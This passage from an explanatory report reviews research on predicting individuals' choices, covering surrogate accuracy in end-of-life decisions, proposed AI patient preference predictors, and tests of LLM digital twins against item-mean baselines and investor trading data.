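
In 2009, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues compared how people expected to respond to a racist remark with how others actually responded. None of the 120 participants were black. Some sat in a room where a black man bumped a white man's knee on his way out, and in some sessions the white man then made a racist remark. These participants later chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. Among people who only read about the remark or watched it on video, about 17 per cent predicted that they would choose the white man. About 63 per cent of those who had been in the room chose him, and they were much less upset than the others had expected to be.

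People don't always flatter themselves, though. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets (2018) staged a real version of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless you divert it towards one. They told students that a painful electric shock would hit a cage of five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a cage with one mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of about 190 students who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button. Of about 80 others who were only asked what they would do, 66 per cent said they would press it. The students who faced the cages had earlier answered ordinary trolley puzzles, but their answers didn't predict who would press.

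In all three experiments, one group imagined the situation and another faced it, so, as in Nora's trial, the results give only a range for how many people would mispredict their own choices. If the two groups of students were alike, between 18 and 50 per cent of them would mispredict what they would do about the mice. The harassment experiment is less uncertain because nobody refused to answer, so nearly everyone who predicted a refusal was probably wrong, although 25 interviews is a small number.

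In a study published in 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked a class of students about a charity flower sale to be held at Cornell University five weeks later. Of the class, 83 per cent said they would buy at least one daffodil, and they expected 56 per cent of other students to buy one. Only 43 per cent of the class did. Even if every buyer had predicted buying, at most 60 per cent of the students' predictions about themselves could have been right, while predicting "no" for everybody would have been right for 57 per cent. The students' guess about other people was much closer to the truth than their guess about themselves, so an AI might learn something by asking a person what people like them would do.

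Economists have measured a similar gap, called hypothetical bias, between what people say they would pay for something and what they actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies that compared the two. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one. The mean was 2.6 times, because a few studies found very large gaps. In a later meta-analysis of 77 studies of consumer goods, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020) found an average overstatement of about 21 per cent. An AI could get the average right by scaling everyone's answers down, but it would then underestimate what people who had answered accurately were willing to pay.

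People are better at predicting their own ordinary behaviour. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran reviewed 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended to do and what they did. Many of those studies were about health habits such as exercise, which people know well. Somebody who has never been seriously ill is less able to say what she would want on a ventilator.

### How well surrogates know the patient

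Under substituted judgment, a surrogate such as Phil's daughter has to work out what the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this the "Counterfactual question". Researchers have tried for decades to measure how well surrogates answer it.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imagined medical scenarios. Patients said which treatments they would want, and surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right in 68 per cent of 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better, and neither did those who had already discussed the patient's wishes. Peter Ditto and colleagues also found, in a 2001 randomized trial with 401 older patients and their surrogates, that having patients write down their wishes and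 discuss them did not make the surrogates more accurate.

In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues found that assuming everyone would give the most common answer predicted older patients' choices about as well as their chosen surrogates did. Even a spouse who knows a patient well may therefore predict the patient's answer no better than someone using a survey of strangers.

One reason seems to be that surrogates consult their own wishes. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. This may help explain why studies disagree about whether surrogates predict too much treatment or too little. A son who would want everything done for himself is likely to predict too much for his mother, and one who dreads hospitals may predict too little. In real cases, families can also choose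 treatment for other reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which families often sought to prolong a relative's life because of religious belief, guilt or unreasonable hopes of improvement.

Patients tend to be more confident in their surrogates than these results justify. In *Substituted judgment*, an older study of chronically ill elderly people, 90 per cent of patients expected their physicians to represent their wishes about resuscitation accurately, and 87 per cent expected the same of their family.

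### The missing answer key

All these studies test surrogates against what competent patients say about imagined illnesses, which may differ from what those patients would have chosen when they were really ill. Suppose a man says he would refuse a ventilator, and his wife predicts that he would accept one. Researchers count her as wrong. But he may be wrong about himself, like the women who imagined refusing to answer the interviewer, and his wife may have seen him change his mind in a crisis before. A surrogate could also score 100 per cent by repeating the patient's own predictions, including the mistaken ones.

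Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why it is hard to check predictions in real cases. The patient can't say what she wants, and there may be no record of it. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, no one can ask her later. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she would choose. Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, add that survivors' answers are open to hindsight bias. Researchers therefore usually treat the patient's last stated wishes as the correct answer.

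Earp and colleagues suggest a somewhat better test, which is to study people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would make predictions from earlier records only, then compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing that ability and, where possible, after they recover. The patients would be answering about an illness they had rather than an imagined one. The test would still not show what they would have said when the doctors needed an answer.

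### Wishes that change

A patient's last stated wishes are also a poor guide if they keep changing. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked patients about their wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. Seriously ill patients tended to be more consistent than older people without serious illness, and patients who had already planned their care were more consistent too.

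A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems less reassuring. In 10 of the 25 studies it covered, at least half of the patients changed their preferences over time. The review linked these changes to passing influences such as mood, current health and how well patients understood their prognosis.

The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Murali and colleagues found more instability in studies that asked patients more often, as we would expect from the repeated-lottery experiments. If a patient has a 20 per cent chance of changing her answer at each repeat, she has a 59 per cent chance of changing it at least once in four repeats, yet each answer still matches the previous one 80 per cent of the time.

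The surrogates' 68 per cent looks better given this instability. If patients repeat 70 per cent of their own answers and the rest is random variation, the most accurate possible predictor would be right between 70 and 82 per cent of the time. A surrogate at 68 per cent would be only two points below that range. But some of the changes are surely real changes of mind, which a surrogate who keeps in touch could follow, and the studies differ too much in their timing to set a precise ceiling. The evidence is also narrow. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that most of it comes from white older adults living at home in North America or Europe, and *The stability of treatment preferences* notes that most of it is from outside cancer care and uses hypothetical scenarios.

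### Predicting from similar people

If the most common answer does about as well as a spouse, a statistical model that adjusts for age, religion and so on might do better. Shalowitz and colleagues raised this possibility in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it in 2014 as the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work:

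1. Researchers survey a large sample of the population. They ask people about their background, health, attitudes, values and relevant experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various medical scenarios.
2. They fit a statistical model that relates people's characteristics to their treatment choices.
3. When a patient can't decide, her doctors enter her characteristics and her medical situation.
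4. The model estimates the probability that she would want each treatment, and her surrogate and doctors take this into account.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) uses the case of S to illustrate the difficulty. S is a married 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The predictor might show that most young women with her background would not want the feeding to continue. That is relevant evidence, but S's own wishes may have been different.

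Their alternative, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor or P4, would learn from S herself. It is a digital twin, made by taking a language model and training it further on one person's records, a process called fine-tuning. The steps are roughly these:

1. S gives permission while she is well, or her surrogate gives it later.
2. The developers collect text by or about her. This might include emails, blog posts, medical records, transcribed conversations with doctors and answers to questionnaires. They could also have her make a series of trade-offs between treatments while she is competent, or ask her relatives what they know.
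3. They fine-tune the model on this material, and can give more weight to her medical questionnaire than to her shopping history by running the model through the questionnaire more times. The starting model could itself have learned from population surveys, which would combine the two approaches.
4. Her doctors or family ask the model which treatment she would want, how strongly she would feel about it, and how she would want others to make the decision, such as how much say her parents should have.
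5. They weigh its answers alongside everything else they know.

The P4 might predict from S's emails that she would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not. It could also cite evidence for its prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that quotes a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke. John's family could read the email and decide how much it mattered.

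### Tests of the predictors

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues built the first working predictor based on machine learning. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent, measured on people whose answers were not used in training. All three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners.

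This is a real improvement over the partners but a modest one over the 68 per cent in the older studies, and the two figures come from different questions. How much the model learned about individuals depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation, because that determines how accurate it could be by giving the same answer for everyone. The participants were answering a survey question, so the model predicts what people say they would want, including any mistakes they make about themselves.

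Language models have scored similarly when predicting treatment choices, but only for synthetic patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients. Each chose between two treatments 48 times, trading off survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. Given only five examples, it was 53 per cent accurate, barely better than chance.

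In a second experiment, reported in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 605 synthetic patients choosing between donated kidneys. GPT-4 predicted 75.5 per cent of the choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80 per cent after seeing five. It may have reached 75.5 per cent mainly by assuming that patients want what most people want, such as a kidney that works for longer. Its average stated confidence, between 76 and 79 per cent, was close to its accuracy, but this doesn't show that its confidence was right for any particular patient.

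A synthetic patient is a set of weights for how much somebody values each feature of a treatment, plus some random noise. These experiments show that GPT-4 can work out the weights from a few examples, but they don't show that it can predict the choices of a real patient, who may be frightened or misread the question. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for language models, from a test on real people's moral choices. Researchers gave the models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict the person's other decisions. The examples helped little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted 82 per cent of the others correctly, or 76 per cent when people could also be undecided. The 20 decisions therefore held enough information, but the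 language models didn't use it well. This result doesn't rule out the P4, which relies on fine-tuning rather than examples in a prompt.

Another approach is to predict how patients will feel after a treatment. Balch and colleagues reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict patients' own reports of pain, mobility or satisfaction, including 17 on knee replacement, the operation Nora is considering. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random patient with a given outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The median of the best reported scores was 0.77, and only one study tested its model on data from elsewhere. Even an excellent model of this kind wouldn't be enough to predict Nora's choice, since she might expect a good result and still refuse surgery because she hates hospitals.

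### Disputes about accuracy

Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance", so the P4 would only have to be somewhat better to be useful. Surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy is well above chance on a yes-or-no question, although they seem to be closer to chance when no option is medically better, which is when the patient's wishes matter most. Critics have objected that the P4 must be much more accurate than surrogates, because it would be expensive and people might use it to overrule a family. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues concede that the case for the P4 is strongest if it is substantially more accurate. They add that a tool no better than a surrogate would still help patients who have no surrogate. That seems right, but the P4 would also need to be more accurate than simply choosing the most common answer in a survey, which might serve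 those patients about as well.

Several critics doubt that language models are reliable enough. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer, and a model that predicts people's other attitudes well may be useless for medical choices. Earp and colleagues accept that a P4 would need extensive testing, and point out that wording affects people's answers too. They assume by analogy that success with other attitudes will carry over to medicine, given the right data. The Swiss predictor, which two of the P4's critics helped to build, is some evidence for this, but it is not a fine-tuned language model.

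Starke and Jox also worried that a P4 could default to the views most common in its original training data and so be wrong about a patient who disagrees with them. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly the personal data influence the model. But developers could easily overlook the problem if they checked only overall accuracy, because a model that predicts the majority's choice for everyone can score well while being wrong about every patient who disagrees. They would have to report results separately for people with unusual wishes, who are also the people a personalised predictor is supposed to help.

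In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient wrote about what she would want, her family can read it themselves, with more context than a model would preserve. If she didn't, the model can at best draw on what similar people want, and its output may read as if it were her own preference. This argument leaves out patients whose records contain thousands of weak clues, which a model might combine better than a family could. But then there would be no email like John's for anyone to check, and we would have to trust the model based on its record with other patients.

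Others have objected that social media posts show how people want to be seen. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their care with a doctor, and that the P4 could use other sources. One group of critics asked for certainty that a decision matches the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate could offer that, and sometimes the patient couldn't either.

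Patients may care about more than accuracy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, agree that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than satisfying their preferences, and present the P4 as a supplement to surrogates rather than a replacement. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent would want a preference predictor involved if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not. Since the P4 is also meant to predict how patients want others to decide for them, it would have to identify those who would not have wanted it used.

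## How well do AI models predict a particular person's choices?

Researchers have mostly tested digital twins on surveys, because thousands of people can answer the same questions and answer them again a few weeks later. They give a language model a record of someone's life or earlier answers, have it fill in a new questionnaire as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. This tests the second degree of change, a new question for the same person, which is much easier to check than a prediction about a patient in a coma.

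### The 85 per cent figure

Papers on digital twins often repeat a figure from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a sociologists' script that covered their life stories and their views on issues such as policing. Park and colleagues put each transcript into the prompt of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and told it to imitate that person. These digital twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about topics such as religion, race relations and public policy. The people themselves answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

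On average, a twin chose the same answer as the person it modelled 69 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing. The people matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. The well-known figure of 85 per cent is 69 divided by 81, so it measures the twins' accuracy relative to people's own consistency.

As with Ruth's coffee orders, a better predictor could beat the standard used in this ratio. If people's answers vary independently around fixed odds, a match rate of 81 per cent means that a perfect predictor would be right between 81 and 90 per cent of the time. The twins' accuracy would then be between 76 and 85 per cent of the highest possible.

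The interviews improved the predictions. The ratio fell to 0.71 when GPT-4o had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and it was no higher when the model had a paragraph the person had written about themselves instead. With a random fifth of the interview transcript, the ratio was still 0.79. For 100 of the participants, Park and colleagues replaced the interview with the person's responses to other survey questions and games, and got 0.76. The two-hour interviews apparently contained information about people that the model couldn't get from their demographics or from questionnaires.

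Participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to give another person or whether to trust them. The interviews did not significantly change the size of the twins' errors in these games. Because the games came closer to real choices than anything else in the test, this result is less encouraging for an AI assistant than the survey results.

### Nineteen new studies

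Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, released Twin-2K-500, a dataset that other researchers can use to build their own twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent of the people's own consistency. This measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.833. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on their survey, so their 85 per cent isn't comparable with the 88 per cent here.

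Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mostly at Columbia University, then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins ran on the full-sized GPT-4.1, with each person's complete record in the prompt. The team compared them with versions of the model given less information about the person, and with answers drawn at random.

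| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Given hundreds of a person's answers, GPT-4.1 reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. This was only 0.014 higher than its accuracy with no information about the person, and the gain over using 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant.

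The correlation column is more informative. For each outcome, it measures whether people whose twins gave high answers also tended to give high answers. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 lets us correctly guess which of two random people will give the higher answer about 56 per cent of the time, a little better than a coin toss.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everybody would rate a free holiday above a parking fine, so a program that predicts the typical rating for each will produce ratings that correlate with yours, even if it has no information about you. Calculating the correlation across people, one question at a time, removes this advantage.

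According to the Scimex news release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based on*, the twins were more accurate for people with high education and income. They tended to answer like a typical member of a group, such as the average woman, and were more optimistic about technology than the people they represented.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could survey fewer people if they also had answers from digital twins. This works only if the twins' answers help predict who will be above or below the average. They reconstructed 12 studies from Twin-2K-500 and added a political study in which people's party loyalty bore directly on the answers, to give the twins a better chance. The twins could reproduce average results, but their answers were little help in identifying which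 individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer records improved some scores but didn't reliably reduce the number of people needed.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose three people rate a proposal from 0 to 100, and their answers are 70, 50 and 30. A program that predicts 50 for all of them is off by 20, 0 and 20, an average error of 13.3, so its accuracy is 86.7 out of 100. Another program predicts 90, 70 and 50. It gets the differences between the people exactly right, but each prediction is 20 points too high, so its accuracy is only 80. The first program scores higher even though it predicts the same answer for everyone.

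*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines how much of the reported success of digital twins comes from predicting the same answer for everyone, such as 50. It reviews 52 studies that used language models to stand in for people, only six of which compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. All six averaged some measure of error or agreement, and a model can do very well on such measures by predicting that every participant will give the average human answer to each question (the item mean).

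They proposed a stricter measure, which they call the de-meaned R². For each person and question, we subtract the item mean from both the real answer and the prediction:

d = answer − item mean

d̂ = prediction − item mean

de-meaned R² = (correlation between d and d̂)²

The correlation is calculated over every person-question pair in the data. In the example, the people's deviations from the mean are +20, 0 and −20. The second program's deviations are +40, +20 and 0, which correlate perfectly with the real ones, so its de-meaned R² is 100 per cent even though every prediction is too high. The program that always predicts 50 has deviations of zero, so it explains none of the differences between people.

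Ahn and colleagues applied both measures to Twin-2K-500, the Columbia studies and two other datasets. One was a 2016 American political survey, for which other researchers had published predictions by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The other was a collection of 210 social science experiments, with predictions by Socrates, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Its developers had trained Socrates on 170 of the experiments, leaving 40 for the test.

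| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Political survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 new experiments | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean, which predicts the average answer to each question for everybody, was more accurate than the language model every time. On Twin-2K-500, its accuracy was 92.6 per cent of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0 per cent for the digital twins. This kind of ratio therefore makes a predictor that treats everybody alike look more faithful to individuals than their digital twins.

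The item mean arguably has an unfair advantage, because Ahn and colleagues calculated it from other participants' real answers to the very question being predicted, which the language models weren't given. Nobody has such answers for a truly new question. This is a fair defence of the models as forecasters of public opinion, but it doesn't support the claim that they know individuals, since the item mean uses no information about the individual and is still more accurate. An AI company could also get such answers fairly cheaply by putting a new question to a few hundred people.

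The twins' predictions did reflect some information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues gave each participant in the Columbia studies the predictions meant for someone else, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² fell from 4.4 per cent to almost nothing. Using each person's full record instead of demographics alone also doubled the score, from 2.2 to 4.4 per cent. Accuracy had shown almost none of this improvement, so it can understate how much personal data contribute as well as overstate how much a twin captures about a person.

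GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but the newer models tested were no better at this task. Peng and colleagues also released predictions from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, which scored between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent. Much stronger models have appeared since, and we can't infer from these results how well those models would do.

### Signal, noise and coriander

To test whether the twins do badly because people's answers are partly random, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions from Twin-2K-500 that the same participants had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. They split each person's deviation from the item mean into stable signal, which the two answers share, and noise, which changes from one occasion to the next. Stable signal made up 61.2 per cent of the variation and noise 38.8 per cent. A predictor's de-meaned R² therefore cannot exceed 61.2 per cent unless the predictor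 has information related to the noise. GPT-4.1-mini's was 5.3 per cent, about an eleventh of this test-retest ceiling.

The stable signal has two parts. Suppose Ruth's answers are usually 5 points above average, whatever the question. That habit is her person signal. If she rates jazz 25 points above average, the remaining 20 points are specific to Ruth and jazz. Ahn and colleagues call this the person-by-item signal, and for a question about coriander it might be strongly negative. Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable signal, 6.4 were person signal and 54.8 were person-by-item signal. At least on these questions, people differ mostly in how they respond to particular things.

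This may explain why long descriptions of people help so little. A personality test can show that Ruth is cheerful and tends to agree with statements, but not whether she likes coriander. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the person signal and about a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal, so much of it is predictable with the right information.

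The twins did much better on questions about policy than on other questions. On ten questions about whether participants supported various policies, they recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions about other subjects, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7. The records include party and ideology, which help a lot in predicting a person's views on policy but very little in predicting most other things.

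That is also a reason not to apply these findings too quickly to Park and colleagues, whose data were not among the four sets. The General Social Survey covers the kind of political and social attitudes that twins predict best, and the interviews covered some of the same topics. Their twins may well have captured more about individuals than the Columbia twins. But it would be risky to expect the same success when an assistant has to choose Ruth's holiday.

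Ahn and colleagues also checked whether the records contained information that the models hadn't used. They fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of a person's other answers while keeping the weights small. Its de-meaned R² was 9.0 per cent in the Columbia studies, twice GPT-4.1's, and 15.4 per cent on Twin-2K-500, nearly three times GPT-4.1-mini's. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other participants' answers to the same question. But its only information about the person being predicted came from the records, so the useful information must have been in them.

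### What fine-tuning did

Two teams had already tried to improve predictions by training models further on human answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, which raised the typical spread of its predictions across people from 63 to 93 per cent of the spread in real answers. But the model became worse at predicting who would differ from the average, and in what direction. The person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the total variation. In a version of GPT-4.1-mini that Toubia and colleagues had fine-tuned on answers from 500 people, this signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

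A program can produce realistic variety by assigning unusual answers at random, without knowing which people would give them. Someone who looked only at the spread of answers could therefore have mistaken the new GPT-4.1 for a great improvement.

The results for Socrates suggest that fine-tuning can also teach a model about particular studies instead of people in general. With ordinary fine-tuning, its de-meaned R² was 7.6 per cent on the experiments in its training data and 0.7 per cent on new ones. A variant trained to prefer real answers over alternatives scored 1.8 per cent on the new experiments, the same as GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training.

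These experiments don't settle whether the P4 would work for incapacitated patients, because they pooled many people's answers, whereas the P4 would learn from one patient's records. They do show that fine-tuning doesn't always make a model more accurate about individuals, and that a better score on some other measure is no evidence that it has.

### Models built to predict people

Some newer systems do better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, a version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trained on more than a million answers and choices from questionnaires, personal writing and online posts. Chiron also learned to score people on 109 psychological traits, such as conscientiousness, so that it would form an organised picture of a person before making predictions.

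In the tests, Chiron received some of the answers or writing of people who were not in its training data and had to predict their exact responses to other questions. It might use a person's views on family and work to predict how justifiable they find cheating on taxes. Across 29 areas of behaviour, it was right 50.4 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 39.3 and 41.8 per cent with the same information. Chiron came first in 28 of the 29 areas.

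This is real progress, and it comes from a fairly small model. Chiron comfortably beat GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are far more capable than GPT-4.1, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough to predict a particular person's choices. Stronger general models now exist and may have narrowed the gap.

It is less clear how much of Chiron's accuracy comes from information about the individual. Its training data included thousands of other people's answers to most of the questionnaires in the test, so it could learn the usual answer to each question and which answers go together. In the 25 areas included in its prediction training, it beat the best competitor by almost 10 percentage points, 52.2 to 42.5. In four areas left out of that training, its lead was only about 2 points, 39.1 to 37.0, even though it had learned to score traits partly from data from three of those questionnaires.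 Most of Chiron's advantage therefore seems to depend on familiar questions. An exact-match score also rewards guessing the most common answer, so we would want to know how often that guess is right.

An assistant may need to predict what someone will do in one situation from what it has seen them do in another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, tested this in October 2026 by having 601 people in the United States do several of 12 short tasks. The tasks involved learning from rewards, taking risks, spotting patterns or sharing money. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

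To test whether a participant's own history from another task mattered, the researchers replaced it with a stranger's. In the tasks about risk and delay, the model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 45 per cent with the right history, 42 per cent with a stranger's and 41 per cent with none. The right history gave the best predictions in all four kinds of task, though the difference was tiny for spotting patterns. The model also had the participant's earlier choices in the task it was predicting, so the history from the other task improved predictions beyond what those choices allowed.

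What people do in one setting helps predict what they will do in another, and a model can learn to use this link. When Asano and colleagues left a task out of this training, the gains were smaller. On nine of the 12 tasks, the model beat a version that had never learned to link the same person's choices across tasks, but it lost on the other three. We should expect modest gains, since even different measures of people's willingness to take risks correlate only weakly.

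A third approach is to train many small models for different sorts of people. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes Anacreon, a system from the company Semilattice that groups people by how they write and trains a separate add-on to Google's Gemma 4 12B for each group. The final system, which Dahiya calls a mixture of minds, has 400 of these add-ons. In a test on shopkeepers and other small merchants who take card payments, the median group scored 0.775 for accuracy with partial credit.

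Dahiya presents this score of 0.775 as a record, but item means scored about 0.76 and 0.77 on the same kind of scale in the Twin-2K-500 and Columbia data. The questions were different, so we can't compare the figures directly, and 0.775 doesn't show that Anacreon can tell one merchant from another. The answers counted as correct also came from a language model, which read people's public writing and inferred how they would have answered. The idea is still sensible, because the average of a well-chosen group may be a much better guess about Ruth than the average of everybody.

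### Predicting what investors do

*Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict people's actions, rather than their survey answers. The study followed 80 people as they traded shares with virtual money at real market prices. After each day's close, the models received a participant's recent trades, holdings, browsing on the trading platform and long-term profile, along with market news. They then predicted whether the participant would trade the next day and, if so, what.

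Participants made no trades on 75.2 per cent of days, so a program that always predicts "no trade" is right that often. The most accurate language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, was right 79.2 per cent of the time. A simple rule that predicts people will carry on as they have recently was right 79.8 per cent of the time, and none of the seven models reliably beat it.

GPT-5.6-Sol achieved its score partly by predicting few trades, and it missed almost two thirds of the days on which people traded. Gemini-3-Flash caught 77 per cent of those days but raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was 68.6 per cent, worse than predicting no trades at all. Which model is better depends on its use, because false alarms are acceptable in an assistant that prepares paperwork in case you trade but not in one that trades for you.

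The models did worse at predicting what people bought or sold. On days when participants traded, the best model, again Gemini-3-Flash, correctly predicted whether they would buy, sell or do both 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 41.4 per cent for always answering "both". Models could name up to five shares a person might buy and five they might sell. The best results were at least one correct share on 41 per cent of buying days and 43 per cent of selling days. On 92 per cent of selling days, at least one share that the participant sold was on a list of candidates the models had received, so the low scores weren't mainly due to the right shares being hard to find.

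GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy at predicting whether an investor would trade fell by 23 percentage points when He and colleagues withheld the investor's recent trades. Removing any other kind of information changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. For this question, the model mostly did what the simple rule does, even though it had detailed information about each investor.

Participants also rated one of the model's explanations of their own behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.4 for how well it matched their general strategy and 2.4 for how well it matched their reasons for the particular decision. As the choice-blindness experiments showed, people can be wrong about their own reasons, so these ratings are weak evidence about why they made their choices. But the ratings fit the pattern in the trades, where the model could describe an investor's general tendencies, such as caution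 or a preference for technology shares, without being able to predict what she would do on a particular day.

The study is small, nobody risked their own money, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6-Sol. But it is the closest of these tests to what a personal assistant would do, because people make a series of decisions while their circumstances keep changing.

### How much better could a model do?

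Noise accounts for only part of the twins' failure on Twin-2K-500. Of every 100 units of variation around the item means, about 39 were noise, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions accounted for 5, and the remaining 56 or so were stable differences between people that the predictions didn't capture. In principle, then, predictions on questions like these could improve a great deal.

A more capable model can't get all of that through better reasoning. The ridge regression's 15 units show that the records held more information than GPT-4.1-mini used, at least for a predictor that can learn from other people's answers. Beyond that, Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the models failed to use clues in the records or the clues weren't there. If nothing Ruth has said or done bears on whether she likes coriander, no model can work out that she hates it, even though her dislike is stable and one question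 would reveal it.

As with Ruth's sleep tracker, better data might explain part of what counts as noise here. But the two sets of answers were only about four weeks apart. Some of the signal that was stable over that period would change over ten years, so old records would be less useful than these figures imply.

Nobody can measure the noise in the same way for the investors, because a day on the stock market can't be repeated. The simple rule's 79.8 per cent may be close to the best possible, or a model that understood each investor might reach 95 per cent. We won't know which until something beats the rule by a wide margin.

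## Do predictions hold up when the circumstances change?

In most of the tests so far, a model predicted how a person would answer a new question while their situation stayed the same. An AI that acts on what someone would have chosen often has to predict their choice in a different situation, such as what Ruth would have ordered at double the price. People who behave alike at ordinary prices may respond differently to higher ones.

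### Predicting a change of mind

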